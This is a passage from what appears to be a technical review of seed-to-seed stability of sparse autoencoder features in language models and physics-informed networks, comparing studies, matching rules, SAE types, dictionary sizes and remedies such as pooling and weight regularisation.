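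To find out how much the two groups matter, they deleted stable and unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction in separate tests. They deleted four times as many unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The deleted unstable features were therefore active more often in total than the deleted stable ones. Even so, deleting them barely changed how much of the activations' variance the SAE explained, while deleting the stable features reduced it considerably. The same pattern appeared when GPT-2 predicted the next token from the damaged reconstruction.

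These results are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show that an auditor could safely ignore unstable features. A feature active on one token in a thousand can have little effect on the average loss and still determine what the model does on that token.

The explanations of the two groups also differed. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

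Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the sparse autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations of its features could still score well, as Heap and colleagues found for other random networks, but most of the stable features disappeared. Retraining therefore revealed a problem here that could not be seen from the explanation scores.

### A shared subspace, divided differently

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that when a feature fails to return, the new run has covered that part of the activation space with different directions rather than ignored it. They computed the leading directions of the space spanned by one run's unstable features, and these directions captured other runs' unstable features almost as well as that run's own.

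A toy model shows how this can happen. Its dictionary had 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. With so many directions crowded into two dimensions, many different sets can produce the same vectors, as several pairs could in the earlier example.

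The result is much less clear-cut in GPT-2. Its activations have 768 dimensions, and the unstable features had an effective rank (a count of dimensions that gives weak ones less weight) of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. The unstable subspace is smaller, but it still has several hundred dimensions and no short label, so knowing that it recurs doesn't yet help much with interpretation. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the toy model doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

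### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 SAEs to learn which features to trust is rarely practical. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M and labelled a feature stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in either.

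A simple classifier then predicted whether each feature was stable from six statistics, all taken from that feature's own run, including how often the feature was active, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction became without it. With 64 active features per input, the classifier ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time (an AUROC of 0.869), compared with 50% for guessing. Lim and colleagues left out features with a match in only one of the other runs, which made the task somewhat easier.

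Frequency alone gave just 0.610. Song and colleagues found a strong link between frequency and similarity, but much of that link came from extremely rare features. Lim and colleagues excluded any feature active on fewer than about 76 tokens per million, which removes most of that low-frequency range.

The best single predictor of whether a feature returned was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between the feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On its own it gave 0.816. Crowded features returned more often, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find the isolated directions, and runs to differ more in crowded regions.

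Crowding could have raised the score trivially, because a feature in a crowded region has more potential matches nearby. Lim and colleagues ruled this out in two ways:

- They rotated the other run's dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted nothing (0.501).
- They compared when matched features were active. The typical correlation between a stable feature and its match was 0.90, while the second-best match had almost none. The agreement was closest in the most crowded regions.

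They suggest that crowded regions hold concepts that every run needs, and that isolated features may be leftovers of the initial weights. The second idea seems plausible because random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a feature that had barely moved from its random starting point would look isolated.

The finding is consistent with the subspace result, because a few thousand directions can lie in a 450-dimensional space and still all be far apart from one another.

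The classifier also worked on models it had not been fitted to. On Pythia-410M it scored 0.819, compared with 0.831 for a classifier fitted to that model. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own range. Without the rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing.

### The collapse at 256 active features

After a billion tokens, 64% of all features were stable with 64 active features per input, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. Most features in the SAE with 256 were never active, which explains part of the drop, but only about 16% of the active ones were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't help much.

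The spark condition, which requires any $2k$ directions to be linearly independent, offers a possible explanation. Pythia-70M has 512-dimensional activations, so a dictionary can meet the condition only up to $k = 256$. At that limit, sets of 512 directions come so close to being dependent that very different codes can give nearly the same reconstruction. Training then does not push two runs towards the same dictionary. The SAEs with 64 or 128 active features were well below this limit.

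### An average of 0.80 with fewer than half the features shared

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from what they count. Here are three imaginary pairs of runs with 100 features each:

| Similarity of each feature to its best match | Average | Share at 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at 1.00 and 60 at 0.67 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 75 at 0.95 and 25 at 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 100 at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |

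In the first pair, 60 features just miss the threshold and count as lost, though they still raise the average. An average of 0.80 guarantees only that more than a third of the features pass, because the rest can each score up to 0.7. Real dictionaries are probably more like the second row. In Lim and colleagues' runs on Pythia-160M, the average best match was 0.80, and 67% of features had a match above the threshold in both of the other runs.

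The matching rule affects the result at least as much as the threshold does. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied two rules to the same SAEs, trained on handwritten digits. The rule that compares only decoder directions found a match above 0.7 for 48% of the features. Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the encoder directions to match, found one for 1.7%.

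| Study and model | Features | A feature counts if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder both match in one other run | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | the same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder matches in one other run | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder matches in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
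| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | decoder matches in two other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M | 16,384 | decoder matches in one other run | under 10% |

The two studies used different layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels as well as different models, so the gap between 42% and 75% doesn't mean that GPT-2 has more reproducible features than Pythia.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because they concern the same layer of the same model and both use decoder directions. Training length may explain part of the difference. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, only 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, however, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

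### All runs saw the data in the same order

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all showed every run the same data in the same order, so their figures measure only the effect of the initial weights. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably made their runs easier to match. If so, fewer features should return when a researcher retrains from scratch on reshuffled text.

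None of them measured how many fewer features return, but Wang and colleagues tested a larger change in their work on ordered SAEs. They trained some SAEs on one large text collection and others on another. The average similarity was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower between runs on different collections than between runs on the same one.

Wang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, with the same initial weights and different text. The ordered SAEs had an average similarity of 0.8 over the whole dictionary. They suspect this was high because the later features had moved very little from their common starting point.

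### TopK against ReLU

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs far more consistent than standard ReLU ones. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose results on GPT-2 include these:

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83.3% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Standard | 91 | 85.6% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 62% | 5.3% |
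| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62% | 3.4% |

With about 60 active features per token, the standard SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. The standard SAE is still more stable when the two reconstruct about equally well, but it then uses 91 features per token compared with 32 for TopK, which makes each activation more work to interpret.

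The sparsity penalty is a reason to expect this result. It can be lower for one of two codes that are equally good under a TopK SAE's objective, as in the example with three directions in a plane. Such a difference also narrows the choice of dictionaries.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also found that standard SAEs trained on GPT-2 learned similar features under different seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier studies found more agreement partly because their SAEs were smaller. Size can't be the whole explanation here, because Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 remained in use.

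Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve only the model's final output rather than reconstruct its activations. The features differed greatly between seeds, but adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers restored the agreement. Evidently, many sets of features can produce the same output if nothing constrains the activations in between.

Song and colleagues are therefore the exception. The model may matter, since all the results in favour of standard SAEs come from GPT-2, while theirs come from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Unused features may also matter, because they stay close to their random starting directions and lower the average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive them. Settling the question would require training both types on the same models, treating unused features the same way, and reporting both the average similarity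 and the share.

### Larger dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features, and concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are mixed:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
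| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 65% | 59% | 4% | 2% |

Increasing the dictionary size made features less consistent across seeds in one case, more consistent in another, and had a modest effect in the other two. The matching rule may explain some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose, because Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same partner, and a larger dictionary offers more potential partners.

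The number of stable features can grow even when their share holds steady or falls. In layer 7 of GPT-2, it rose from about 7,300 in the smaller dictionary to about 28,300 in the larger one. The larger dictionary therefore suits someone who wants as many reproducible features as possible, but perhaps not someone who wants to trust a feature picked at random. Some of the additional features are presumably finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary.

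### Remedies that constrain the dictionary

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 for vision models. These SAEs tie each dictionary direction to reference points taken from the training data. The data are the same in every run, so the directions should be too. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

A more basic objection, from *Aligned Training* (2026), is that the gain in stability comes from runs sharing their initialisation, not from the archetypes. If so, this is another case where runs agree because the experimenters didn't vary one of their choices. *Aligned Training* attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder being free to move independently, and reports that keeping them aligned makes both standard and TopK SAEs more consistent.

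Wang and colleagues also tested their ordered SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with nine runs of 4,096 features each. Its early features were more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs, a related design that orders features only in groups. This advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and the ordered SAE was less consistent over the whole dictionary. It also takes more computation to train, and its reconstructions were slightly worse. The method suits someone who plans to interpret only a few hundred important features.

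Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But this share counts only features still in use, and the penalty shut down about 90% of the SAE's features. With 40 active features per input, 1,699 out of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore rose much less sharply than the percentage, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

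They also used the features to steer the model, and the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid explanation. If those count as failures, the 13.0% drops to 8.0%.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features, which would be the obvious test.

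### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues left the training of each SAE unchanged and combined the results:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds.
2. Put all their features into one pool and drop near-duplicates.
3. Keep the 16,384 features that recur most often.
4. Use them as the starting dictionary of a new SAE and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its features were easier to explain (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly better at detecting known concepts, but it did slightly worse on two concept-removal tests. Even a pool from four runs produced a dictionary in which most features recur often.

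By contrast, the other methods they tried for reducing instability, such as changing the SAE type or giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary little, made the reconstructions worse. The main drawback of pooling is that it requires training all the source SAEs. The brief final training also made some features less reproducible again, perhaps because less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

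A pooled dictionary is stable largely because its features were chosen for recurring across runs. A more demanding test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them. Pooling also discards some interpretable features, such as the legal-language feature that Paulo and Belrose could interpret even though it had no close counterpart in the other run.

### A physics network whose dictionaries barely match

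Conclusions about what a network does may stay the same even when the dictionaries differ. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report a result of this kind for physics-informed neural networks, which take a position and a time as input and learn to output the solution of a differential equation, such as the one that governs heat flow. They trained three networks on each of six problems, and three SAEs on each network.

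The dictionaries had very little in common. Matched directions had an average similarity of 0.353, and only 1–2% of matches exceeded 0.7. Two random dictionaries of this size, with 512 directions in 128 dimensions, would average up to about 0.27. The low similarity is unsurprising because between 77 and 141 features were active at a time, and the spark condition can't hold in 128 dimensions when more than 64 features are active.

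Patil and colleagues then looked for features that track physical quantities, such as the steepness of the temperature curve. They removed each of these features from the network's last hidden layer and measured how concentrated the effect was. On average, 80% of the change in the output fell within 32% of the space-time region. When they removed a component found by principal component analysis or ICA, 80% of the change was spread over 59% of the region.

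The paper describes this localisation as stable across seeds even though the dictionaries are not. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the paper compares different physics networks rather than different SAEs trained on the same network. The text also gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six problems, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33.

The measure itself is also rather undemanding. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so removing a feature changes the output at each point in proportion to how active the feature is there:

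$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,\big(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k\big).$$

Here $z_k$ is the feature's activity, $d_k$ its direction and $W_{\text{out}}$ the output weights. The localisation therefore depends only on where the feature is active. Any SAE that keeps its features inactive over most of the region will score well, whichever features it has learned. Patil and colleagues already have three SAEs for every network, so they could test their claim directly by removing the best feature for steepness from each one and checking whether the output changes in the same places.
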